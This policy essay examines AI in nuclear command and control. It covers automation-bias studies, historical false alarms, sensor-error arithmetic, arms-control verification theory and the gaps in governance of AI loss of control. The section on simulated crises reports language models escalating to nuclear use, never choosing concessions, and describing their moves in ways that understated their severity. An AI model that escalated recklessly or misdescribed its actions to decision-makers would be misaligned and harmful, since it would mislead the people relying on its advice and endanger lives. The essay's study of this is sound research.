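Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, argued in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that bringing AI into nuclear decision-making would mean "ceding judgment to AI" even with a human in the loop (transcript, CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). His example was the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He said its operators were nominally in control but did not understand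 what the system was doing.

Three people died in those accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a combination of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. So Scharre simplifies when he says that the machine was in control. The operators were working under a decision people had already made about how much to rely on it.

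### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine has raised no alert. In a missile-warning centre, they might pass on a false alarm or miss a real attack. People also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from software, which is known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

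Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take advice from AI in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

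People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after seeing an AI's advice. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly had "extensive testing and training". The experiment therefore measures reliance on software better than it measures bias.

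Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias when they repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, looking only at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that when the AI was wrong, cadets changed a correct answer to match it about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for civilians.

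This is mildly good news, and it undercuts the earlier study's assumption that there was no reason to expect the public and military personnel to differ at this task. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told that testing was still under way. Civilians changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' results but cannot prove it, partly because the civilians took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

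The two groups looked equally averse to good advice, rejecting it in about 45% of all trials with AI advice. This figure is harder to interpret because the number of trials suggests that the researchers also counted people who had been right from the start and kept their answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own judgment.

None of this gives an error rate for nuclear warning. The cadets were students working alone on a survey, with a few bonus points at stake, while warning officers are specialists who work in teams, follow set procedures and would be under far more pressure. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat when the software does not flag it.

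Kahn and colleagues also quote an older review, whose finding may matter more. It concluded that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Missile-warning software would look very accurate in peacetime, because a program that reports no attack is right every day there isn't one, however badly it might perform if one came. Officers could spend whole careers learning to trust it without ever seeing it detect a real attack.

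### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the US and Canadian air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

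In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five. He also knew the system was new and might not work properly, so he told his superiors it was malfunctioning. Su and colleagues treat the incident as a warning against relying on automated systems that are immature or poorly tested.

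Scharre uses Petrov to argue that humans understand context and machines do not. The two American cases support a different conclusion, because the officers relied on one set of machines to find the fault in another. The sensors were working, but the computers that gathered and displayed their data were faulty. The officers discovered this because they could bypass those computers and compare their output with data taken directly from the sensors.

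Petrov had no such second source, so he relied on his idea of what an attack ought to look like. He was right, but another officer might have reasoned differently, and a small real attack would have looked much the same on his screen. In the three false alarms, what helped was a second source that did not share the fault or an officer willing to doubt the system, but three cases that ended well cannot show how often people would catch a false alarm.

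### What a second alarm is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that second source. Suppose officers check for an attack a million times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack each time. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack.

The sensor would detect 99 of the 100 real attacks. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks, so only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. Even with such an accurate sensor, most alarms would be false because real attacks are so rare.

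If a second sensor were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 98 of the 100 attacks would set off both. They would give a false alarm together only once, because the second sensor would repeat one in a thousand of the first one's false alarms. If both raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99%.

Finally, suppose that one AI model processes the data from both sensors, and whenever it mistakes sunlight for a missile in the satellite data, it also wrongly finds a missile in the radar data. Officers would see two alarms, but the second would add no information, and the chance of a real attack would still be about 9%. If they believed that the alarms were independent, they would tell the president that the chance was 99%.

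The table adds some intermediate cases. "Better software" means that each sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms.

| Arrangement | Real attacks detected, per million checks | False alarms, per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, one false alarm in ten shared | 98 | 101 | 49% |
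| Two sensors with better software, all errors shared | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors with better software, independent errors | 98 | 0.01 | 99.99% |

If the sensors share even one false alarm in ten, a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. A much better model that handles both channels gives a less trustworthy warning than two mediocre programs that work separately. An engineer who tested each channel on its own would see a tenfold improvement and might not notice that a double alarm had become less trustworthy.

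If the two alarms are independent, officers who wait for both before believing in an attack will also miss more attacks, about 2% instead of 1%. Su and colleagues point out that the fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt more AI.

The officers' estimate of the chance of an attack before any alarm matters as much as the sensors' reliability. In a severe crisis, they might reasonably put that chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm would then mean a 91% chance that the attack was real, even though the sensor was no more reliable. If the officers believed there was a crisis partly because of another AI system's faulty analysis of intelligence, that error would make a false alarm more convincing.

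Real warning systems are more complicated than this, and a satellite and a radar probably share some errors but not all. Pathfinder merges data from many sensors, but Mishra and Reiner don't show that the United States relies on a single model's output to judge whether it is under nuclear attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

The president also has to choose a response, and the concern here is large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers have tested these models by having them play national leaders in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, both from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and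 China.

Payne's own simulation used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, with no numbers to mark their severity. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

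| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching threats of a strategic nuclear strike | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2  chose options just short of it, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war. Since Payne counts those accidents as all-out war, accidents may have raised the other percentages as well.

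GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Testers who had tried only the open-ended scenarios would have thought the model was cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all four of those games against other models. A president deciding whether to launch before enemy missiles land would have a deadline of minutes.

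The options the models never chose may matter most for a human who makes the final decision. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. If a model with this tendency drew up a list of options for the president, it might leave out any way to back down. The president would still make the final decision, but he might not see the option he would have preferred.

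The models' explanations of their moves would not have helped much either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. In another, GPT-5.2 described an expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled" and limited to military targets. An adviser who read only that description might have thought the option was milder than it was.

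These results are weak evidence about real command systems. Each model played only 14 sides, so a single game changes its percentages by seven points. The scenarios also encouraged boldness. One leader had a reputation for unpredictability, and in some scenarios a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Most importantly, the models played leaders, with no officers to question them and no human to make the decision. Nobody has publicly proposed giving a language model that job. The companies have since released newer models, which might behave differently.

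A better test would have models advise people and measure whether the advice changed their choices. It would also need to cover more than escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) begins to do this by including scenarios on proliferation and arms control.

It is unclear how close any of this is to being used. Experts at a February 2025 workshop could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI for its nuclear command system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But planning and intelligence also shape nuclear decisions,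 and the Pentagon is moving quickly in both areas.

### The case for AI in early warning

Chris McGuire thinks the pledge should restrict only the decision to use nuclear weapons. He told ChinaTalk that pressing the button "must stay with the president" but that AI has to be "throughout" the command system.

Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate, argued that missile-warning sensors and the systems that assess an attack already use AI. The faster a machine can characterise the signal and work out the flight path, she said, the more of the president's half-hour is left for thinking. She argued that AI could also improve planning and exercises before any crisis. She would rule out almost no use of AI except the automated release of weapons, though she admitted to exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate.

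The invented figures support part of this argument, since better software in two separate channels would leave almost no false double alarms. A ban on AI everywhere in the system would give up that improvement. If the ban covered older rule-based programs, it would also remove software that already sorts missile warnings. People are not a safe alternative by default either, as the *Vincennes* case showed.

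Scharre replied that software that is right 80% or 90% of the time may be good enough in many fields but not in this one. There are no data from a nuclear war to train a system on, so a real attack would be unlike anything in its training data. An enemy could also corrupt that data in ways that stayed hidden until a war. His claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations was too sweeping, and general-purpose models have improved since. But Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now used in nuclear command as narrow tools that cannot apply what they learn from one task to another. Better models would not solve the problem of testing either, because nobody can check a warning system against a real attack.

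The two agreed more than the debate format made it seem. Scharre did not object to using AI to design computer chips, and he wanted to separate such uses from those involved in decisions. Missile warning is hard to place in either category.

The argument that AI would give leaders more time is weaker than it sounds. The experts at the workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would cancel out the time saved. They also noted that a government can give its leaders more time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine, and that nobody had compared these with AI. A president prepared to wait until the missiles had landed would gain far more time than any software could provide.

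Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, is more cautious than McGuire. He led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone video with AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects AI to be very useful for warhead design and safety, and accepts that it might improve early warning. But he thinks the dangers of speeding up nuclear decisions, or of involving fewer people in them, probably outweigh the benefits.

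He thinks giving a machine launch authority is a well-understood danger and fairly easy to forbid. He worries more about false confidence. An error in one system could spread to others, and an intelligence report written with a language model could influence a nuclear plan without anyone in the command centre knowing.

Shanahan also writes that there is no evidence any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This contradicts both Mineiro and the workshop, which found AI already in use for early warning and signal processing. They probably mean different things by AI. The workshop's clearest American examples were older rule-based programs, while Shanahan is mainly concerned with newer systems. A promise about "AI" in nuclear command would be ambiguous in the same way.

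McGuire is right that a general ban would be a mistake, and Shanahan is right that leaving the launch decision to the president does not deal with the other risks. These positions are compatible, because a state could use AI widely in early warning and still set strict conditions for how people receive and check its output.

### What effective control would need

One such condition comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Su and colleagues' summary of the 2024 UN report, states say people need enough information about what a weapon can do and the situation in which they are using it. A president relying on a warning system needs much the same information, but he would rarely have time to examine the system himself, so the officers who brief him would have to do most of that work.

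The officers would need a source of warning that did not pass through the same model, and a way to look at the sensor data directly, as their predecessors did in 1979 and 1980. Engineers would have to test the channels together as well as separately, because shared errors only appear when both are running. The officers should also know how well the software has been tested and where it fails. The West Point cadets did at least pay attention to this information when they had it.

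The president should know when AI has influenced what he is told. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure should also cover the options themselves. If software ranks them, someone should be able to see which ones it dropped, including the option to wait, and put them back.

People would also have to stay able to do the work without the machine. The workshop participants warned that skills fade when operators rely on automation, and that staff might panic if it failed. Exercises could include false alarms from software that had been right for months, so that officers get used to doubting it. Officers would also need the authority to act on their doubts, because Petrov's judgment would have been of little use in a system that passed the alarm directly to the country's leaders.

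Much of this could fall under the wider American promise, but the Lima sentence requires none of it. The Federation of American Scientists found no American guidance or agreed measures for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command, and recommended writing them while modernisation of the system is still at an early stage. A separate channel for checking the software will be much harder to add once the new equipment is in place.

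## Why was the promise easy to make and hard to turn into an agreement?

A government could build all these safeguards into its command system without telling anyone, or promise human control and build none of them, and other countries would find it hard to tell which it had done. This may be why nuclear powers were willing to make the promise in their own documents but resisted texts that other states had drafted. There are other possible reasons, and four cases from 2022 to 2026 can help test them.

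### Five explanations and four cases

The table gives the response that each explanation would lead one to expect from the nuclear powers, and whether they responded that way.

| Explanation | P3 paper, 2022 | Lima, 2024 | UN vote, 2025 | NPT drafts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happened* | *Three powers made the promise* | *Two powers affirmed it* | *No nuclear-armed state voted in favour* | *The conference president deleted it* |
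| The promise gave up nothing states wanted | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: correct | Some resistance, since the text covered all of NC3: partly correct | Acceptance: wrong |
| Leaders want to keep launch authority themselves | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: wrong | Acceptance: wrong |
| The promise required no disclosure | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: correct | Resistance: correct | Acceptance of the sentence: wrong |
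| Few states took part and the disaster was easy to picture | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: correct | Resistance: correct | Resistance: correct |
| Nuclear powers wrote the words themselves | Acceptance: correct | Acceptance: correct | Resistance: correct | Resistance, mainly from powers whose wording it was not: partly correct |

The promise required governments to give up little, which explains the two successes well. Governments have found the scenario of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow", according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The P3 also promised human involvement in warning and communications, where they do want AI, but they could keep that promise by leaving people in place beside the software. The same reason does not explain what happened in 2026, when the sentence in the NPT draft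 went no further than what the five had already said.

Governments could also find human control harder to accept. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired a cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. A government in that position might come to see human control as a sacrifice.

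Leaders plausibly want to keep the decision for themselves, which fits the behaviour of the four governments that repeated their pledges while declining to support the UN resolution. But leaders who want this should welcome the principle whoever drafted the text. The 2025 votes and Russia's 2026 objection do not fit that expectation.

Disclosure may not explain why the promise was hard to turn into an agreement. The General Assembly asked for published doctrines, but informing others was voluntary, and the P3 did not mention it when they explained their vote. The explanation has some support, because the P3 paper and the Lima sentence required no disclosure, and RSIS lists disclosure among Pakistan's complaints.

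The NPT drafts are stronger evidence against this explanation. In the same revision that deleted the sentence on human control, conference president Viet proposed letting members question the five nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. If fear of disclosure had been decisive, Viet would probably have kept the sentence and dropped the proposal for questions.

The number of states fits the outcomes in all four cases but not in a fifth, the P5. There are only five of them, and each has published some version of the pledge, but they still have no joint statement. The vividness of the disaster can't explain the different outcomes either, because the disaster was the same each time. It may explain why governments made a promise about launch decisions and not about, say, the software that ranks a president's options. Vaddi mentioned *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* when he described to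 ChinaTalk how old the worry is. Yet Pentagon staff found the idea odd in 2021, so the people closest to the weapons apparently didn't have the disaster in mind.

The remaining possible explanation is that nuclear powers accepted what they had written and resisted most of what others wrote. But the Assembly quoted the Lima sentence and the Franco-British promise, and the NPT draft would have welcomed the five powers' own statements. Neither text won their support. Pakistan, however, endorsed the Seoul *Blueprint for Action* even though the document's wording on nuclear use came from the P3.

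Governments probably want to keep control over what the promise means and who may ask about it. In a separate statement on its votes in 2025, the United States asked other countries to reintroduce their nuclear resolutions only every two or three years, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year". It was complaining about nuclear resolutions in general, but Mexico had just added another one to the agenda.

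Four cases are too few to settle the question. The two successes had few authors, no disclosure and wording that the participants chose, while the two failures lacked at least two of these advantages. The P5 could have had all three and still produced nothing, which suggests that relations among the five also matter, independently of these advantages. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about arms control in general: verification becomes a serious question only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. At present they do not seem to be.

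### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments that were open to a deal would still have to decide how to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree on the same balance of power for less money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can dispel this fear by letting inspectors in, but that states often refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

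In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers a settlement of whatever the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when monitors have access. The state that could arm will keep to the deal if

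δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what a successful cheat gets minus what it would get as punishment. *δ* discounts future gains. The expression in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone can see the new weapons or because it fails and the monitors notice the attempt.

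In an invented example that ignores the discount for the future, the deal saves 2 units, a successful cheat gains 5, an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and each attempt uses up 0.1. The expected gain from cheating is then 1.4, so the threat of losing the 2 units deters it only if the chance of exposure is at least 70%. The 30% of attempts that succeed expose the cheat anyway. Monitors must supply the other 40 percentage points by detecting about 57% of failed attempts.

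Too much monitoring can also prevent a deal, because the more a state learns about its rival, the better it would do if it attacked. At some point it would rather attack than keep to the deal. If that point is a detection rate of 80%, any rate from 57% to 80% will work. If it is 40%, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. A deal is harder to reach when inspectors could also learn other secrets located beside what they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman call these secrets "colocated".

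They find this pattern in several periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could observe under construction, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The trade-off can also ease. The United States and the Soviet Union found it severe when they first negotiated over medium-range missiles, but mild enough in later negotiations to accept inspections.

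The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each setting, not that it caused all of that spending. Politics at home matters too. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book describes how uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

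### Inspecting software in a command system

Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would arm if there were no deal. They set the opposite case aside as uninteresting, since nobody needs an agreement to prevent something that nobody wants to do. The promise about launch decisions may be close to that case. If automating the launch were worth only 0.3 units in the example above, the expected gain would be 0.09, which is less than the cost of trying, so a government would keep its promise even if no one were monitoring it.

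Governments want AI in the rest of the chain, so a limit there would need checking. The entries in this table are inferences from the theory and from public information about the American system.

| Function | Reason to automate | What an inspector would have to see | What else the inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising a launch | Fear that an attack will kill the leaders | That no order can go out without a person | How crews recognise a valid order |
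| Missile warning | Faster analysis and fewer false alarms | The software and the officers' checks on it | What the sensors miss and how to fool them |
| Preparing options | Minutes of work instead of hours | Which options the software drops and who reviews them | War plans |
| Sending the order | Finding a route around damage or jamming | The routing software and the operator's part in it | Which links would survive an attack |

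The promise is easy to keep for the first row of the table but hard to verify for all the others. An inspector can count missiles without reading the war plan, but to check whether software has narrowed a president's options, the inspector would have to read those options. A single visit would also prove little, because engineers could load a different program soon after the inspector left.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the theory to technology with both civilian and military uses. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and by how widely each has spread through armed forces and the economy. Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to tell from military enrichment, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But enrichment is a niche activity, so a country can admit inspectors without exposing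 the rest of its armed forces. This helps explain why countries without nuclear weapons accepted intrusive inspections under the NPT.

Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements in what they call the "dead zone", which covers technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. They expect AI to fall into it, because the difference between civilian and military systems would be hidden in the code and the same methods will serve many purposes. This forecast is based on other technologies and concerns AI in general. The part of a command system that carries only nuclear orders has a narrower use, so it might be easier to isolate and inspect. That advantage shrinks as nuclear forces share more satellites and networks with conventional ones.

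Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies, which other states can observe, instead of which ones they own. They concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be tolerable after a cyberattack on a warning satellite, but it is useless after an automated launch.

Perry World House is more optimistic, arguing that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so an agreement would not go out of date as fast as people fear. Because the technology is commercial, some of the standards and testing methods are public, and diplomats could refer to them without revealing a classified programme. This would help them write a standard, but not find out whether a rival's command centre met it.

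The trade-off is a good explanation for why a verified agreement on NC3 would be so difficult, but it does not explain why the texts of 2025 and 2026 failed. Neither text required an inspection, and a government could have accepted the sentence in the NPT draft without showing anyone its code.

### Why states wait

Canfil (2019) observes in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, that arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has, even when states could have foreseen them. Canfil attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a technology hides its work to prevent copying, and its rivals hide theirs, so the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually in use or close to it, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

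Canfil uses a formal model of how states learn about each other to argue that a state leading in a technology will want early limits only if it suspects its lead will be short. The evidence comes from two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and from data on agreements since 1850 that restricted a technology in advance.

The human-control pledge looks like one of these rare early restrictions, since no state is known to have given AI the authority to launch. But it took no special foresight, because no state had to give up a lead. AI for early warning and decision support fits Canfil's argument more closely. The United States and China each keep their military software secret, and neither can be sure how advanced the other's is. Each has a reason to delay agreeing to limits until it knows more, and by then both may be using the software.

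Russia and India both told the UN that states did not yet understand the subject well enough, as we would expect if this account is right. But a government that never wanted limits would say the same thing. Offering a private exchange of information about progress could separate uncertain governments from unwilling ones, because only the uncertain ones would have much reason to accept.

### Perimeter

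The Soviet retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is the strongest evidence that a state might want to automate a launch. It entered service in the 1980s. Its central component is a small number of command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces while in flight. Russia's missile commander, Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but how it works today is secret.

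Former Soviet insiders have disagreed about whether the system needed people to carry out a launch. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it, described it as only partly automatic. The leadership would activate it in a crisis, and it would then look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it could not, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. Others have described a version that needed no crew, but it is unclear whether anyone built it.

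If Yarynich was right, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but in a weak position. The crew would have to rely on the system's own sensors to know what had happened, with no president to consult and perhaps nobody outside to call. A British submarine captain who opens the prime minister's letter may also be acting for a government that no longer exists, but he at least has its written instructions and judges for himself that contact is lost.

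The crewed version of Perimeter would satisfy the Lima sentence. It fits less well with Russia's 2026 report, in which the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons, unless activating the system counts as his decision. It would break the P3's promise if nobody checked what the sensors reported. An uncrewed version could satisfy any of these wordings only if activating it counted as human control. Either version could run on simple rules without AI, so a promise that restricted only AI might not cover Perimeter.

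Perimeter also weakens the argument from leaders' self-interest. A leader who wants to keep the decision for himself has a reason to keep machines out of it while he is alive, but he gives up no power to a system that acts only when he can no longer respond. He may even find such a system reassuring, because it lets him wait for better information instead of launching on an uncertain warning.

Perimeter might explain Russia's reluctance to accept shared language. ChinaTalk claims in the introduction to its interview with Vaddi and Chris McGuire that Russia needs an automated chain of nuclear command and the United States does not. If so, Moscow would have a reason to avoid any definition of human control that Perimeter did not meet. This is conjecture, and Russia did not mention the system in its known objections at the UN and the NPT conference.

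There is also evidence against the Perimeter explanation. Russia promised "decisive human involvement" in its own report, when it could have stayed silent. The P3, which have no known system of this kind, also opposed the UN resolution. Perimeter might help to explain why Russia dislikes precise definitions, but it poorly explains Russia's objection to the NPT sentence, which defined nothing and was vague enough to allow a version of Perimeter with a crew.

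### Giving the promise some content

Vaddi says much of the discussion outside government is now about how to turn the shared statements "into something real". In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states, ideally a binding one, followed by technical talks, regular reports and independent audits. These and other proposals differ a good deal in what they would let outsiders see.

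The UN resolution asked for published doctrine. A doctrine shows how a government interprets its promise, for example whether an officer must check a warning before it reaches the president, but not what happens in the command centre. Publishing it may matter most at home, where legislators and officers could cite it to oppose a programme that departed from it. A rival might notice such a dispute in a country with open politics, but would be much less likely to notice one in China or Russia.

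Su and colleagues want states to specify which actions must stay under human oversight, and they suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the particular features of AI systems that they find destabilising. Governments may also differ on what "NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) means. According to their study, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American meaning covers the whole infrastructure from sensors to the direction of forces. Two governments could therefore promise human control over NC3 and mean different things. Shared definitions would let outsiders see whether two promises match and make it harder for a government to explain away a known violation, but they would not help anyone detect one.

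*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a common set of tests for American systems. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions. They would also watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it. The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would run the tests, and AI specialists would join the council that oversees nuclear weapons programmes.

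This is probably the most useful of the proposals for preventing a false warning, because it tests people and software together. Outsiders would learn little from it, since realistic tests may need highly sensitive data and the results would reveal weaknesses. The United States could still publish the method without the scores. China would then know what the United States considers an acceptable test, though not whether any system had passed it. The memo acknowledges that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

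Non-governmental experts from the five powers suggested keeping neural networks out of military systems. An outsider would find this almost impossible to check, because a neural network and an older program can produce the same message. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which more than 60 specialists mostly discussed the functions AI might perform. The organisers' options include setting clear limits on AI in launch-related functions and favouring safer uses such as maintenance, while taking care that the software does not spread into more sensitive work.

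A function is easier to check than a model if it depends on hardware. If an order could reach the missiles only after two people had closed a physical switch, an inspector might confirm that the switch existed and that no cable bypassed it, without reading any code. The inspection would still reveal something about how launches work, and it would cover only one site. Kimball's "firebreaks", which would automatically block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, would be harder to demonstrate if they were software.

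The participants also wanted AI companies to rule out the use of their systems in launch authority. Such a commitment is more visible than most military promises because anyone can read a company's published terms. But each commitment covers only one supplier, and a government can turn to another company or build its own model.

Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on how they limit the risks. Auditors with security clearances could look at things that no foreign inspector would see. But a rival would have to trust those auditors, who would presumably be citizens of the country they were auditing, so their reports might reassure that country's parliament more than its enemies.

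Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. This would reduce the temptation to automate more than the other measures would, because saving minutes would matter less. Outsiders could also observe part of the change. For instance, if a country stored its warheads away from its missiles, satellites might see the vehicles needed to reunite them. But the nuclear powers would have to change how they plan to fight a nuclear war, and none of their promises about human control requires that.

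## Why do wider risks of losing control of AI have no home in these forums?

All of these proposals concern AI that a government has chosen to use in its own nuclear command system. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible. This could begin elsewhere, such as in a company's laboratory. The nuclear forums have no authority there, and the bodies that deal with civilian AI mostly cannot address military uses.

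### What each body may deal with

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and models that companies offer or use in the European Union. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe can join it. The UN created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025.

| Body or text | Subject | What it leaves out | Can it act on loss of control? |
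|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The spread of nuclear weapons, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy | AI, unless it affects one of these | No. A review conference could at most agree on a recommendation about AI and nuclear weapons |
| P5 process | Nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and NPT duties | Nothing formally, but each of the five can refuse a subject | It could discuss dangers to nuclear command, but has no powers |
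| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Military AI and international security | Civilian AI, because of its subject | No. It asked states for their views |
| Resolution 80/58 (2025) | The same | Civilian AI, expressly | No. It set up a three-day exchange of views |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | All other AI | Only for such weapons, if states agree on rules |
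| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Responsible military use of AI | Civilian AI | It asks armed forces to be able to switch off systems that misbehave, but binds no one |
| UN scientific panel | Evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI | Military AI | It can assess the evidence but not prescribe a response |
| UN Global Dialogue | International cooperation on AI | Military AI | It can discuss the subject for up to two days a year |
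| EU AI Act | AI on the European market | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before release | Yes, for the most powerful general-purpose models on that market |
| Council of Europe convention | AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence, and most research before release | Only through the laws of the countries that join |

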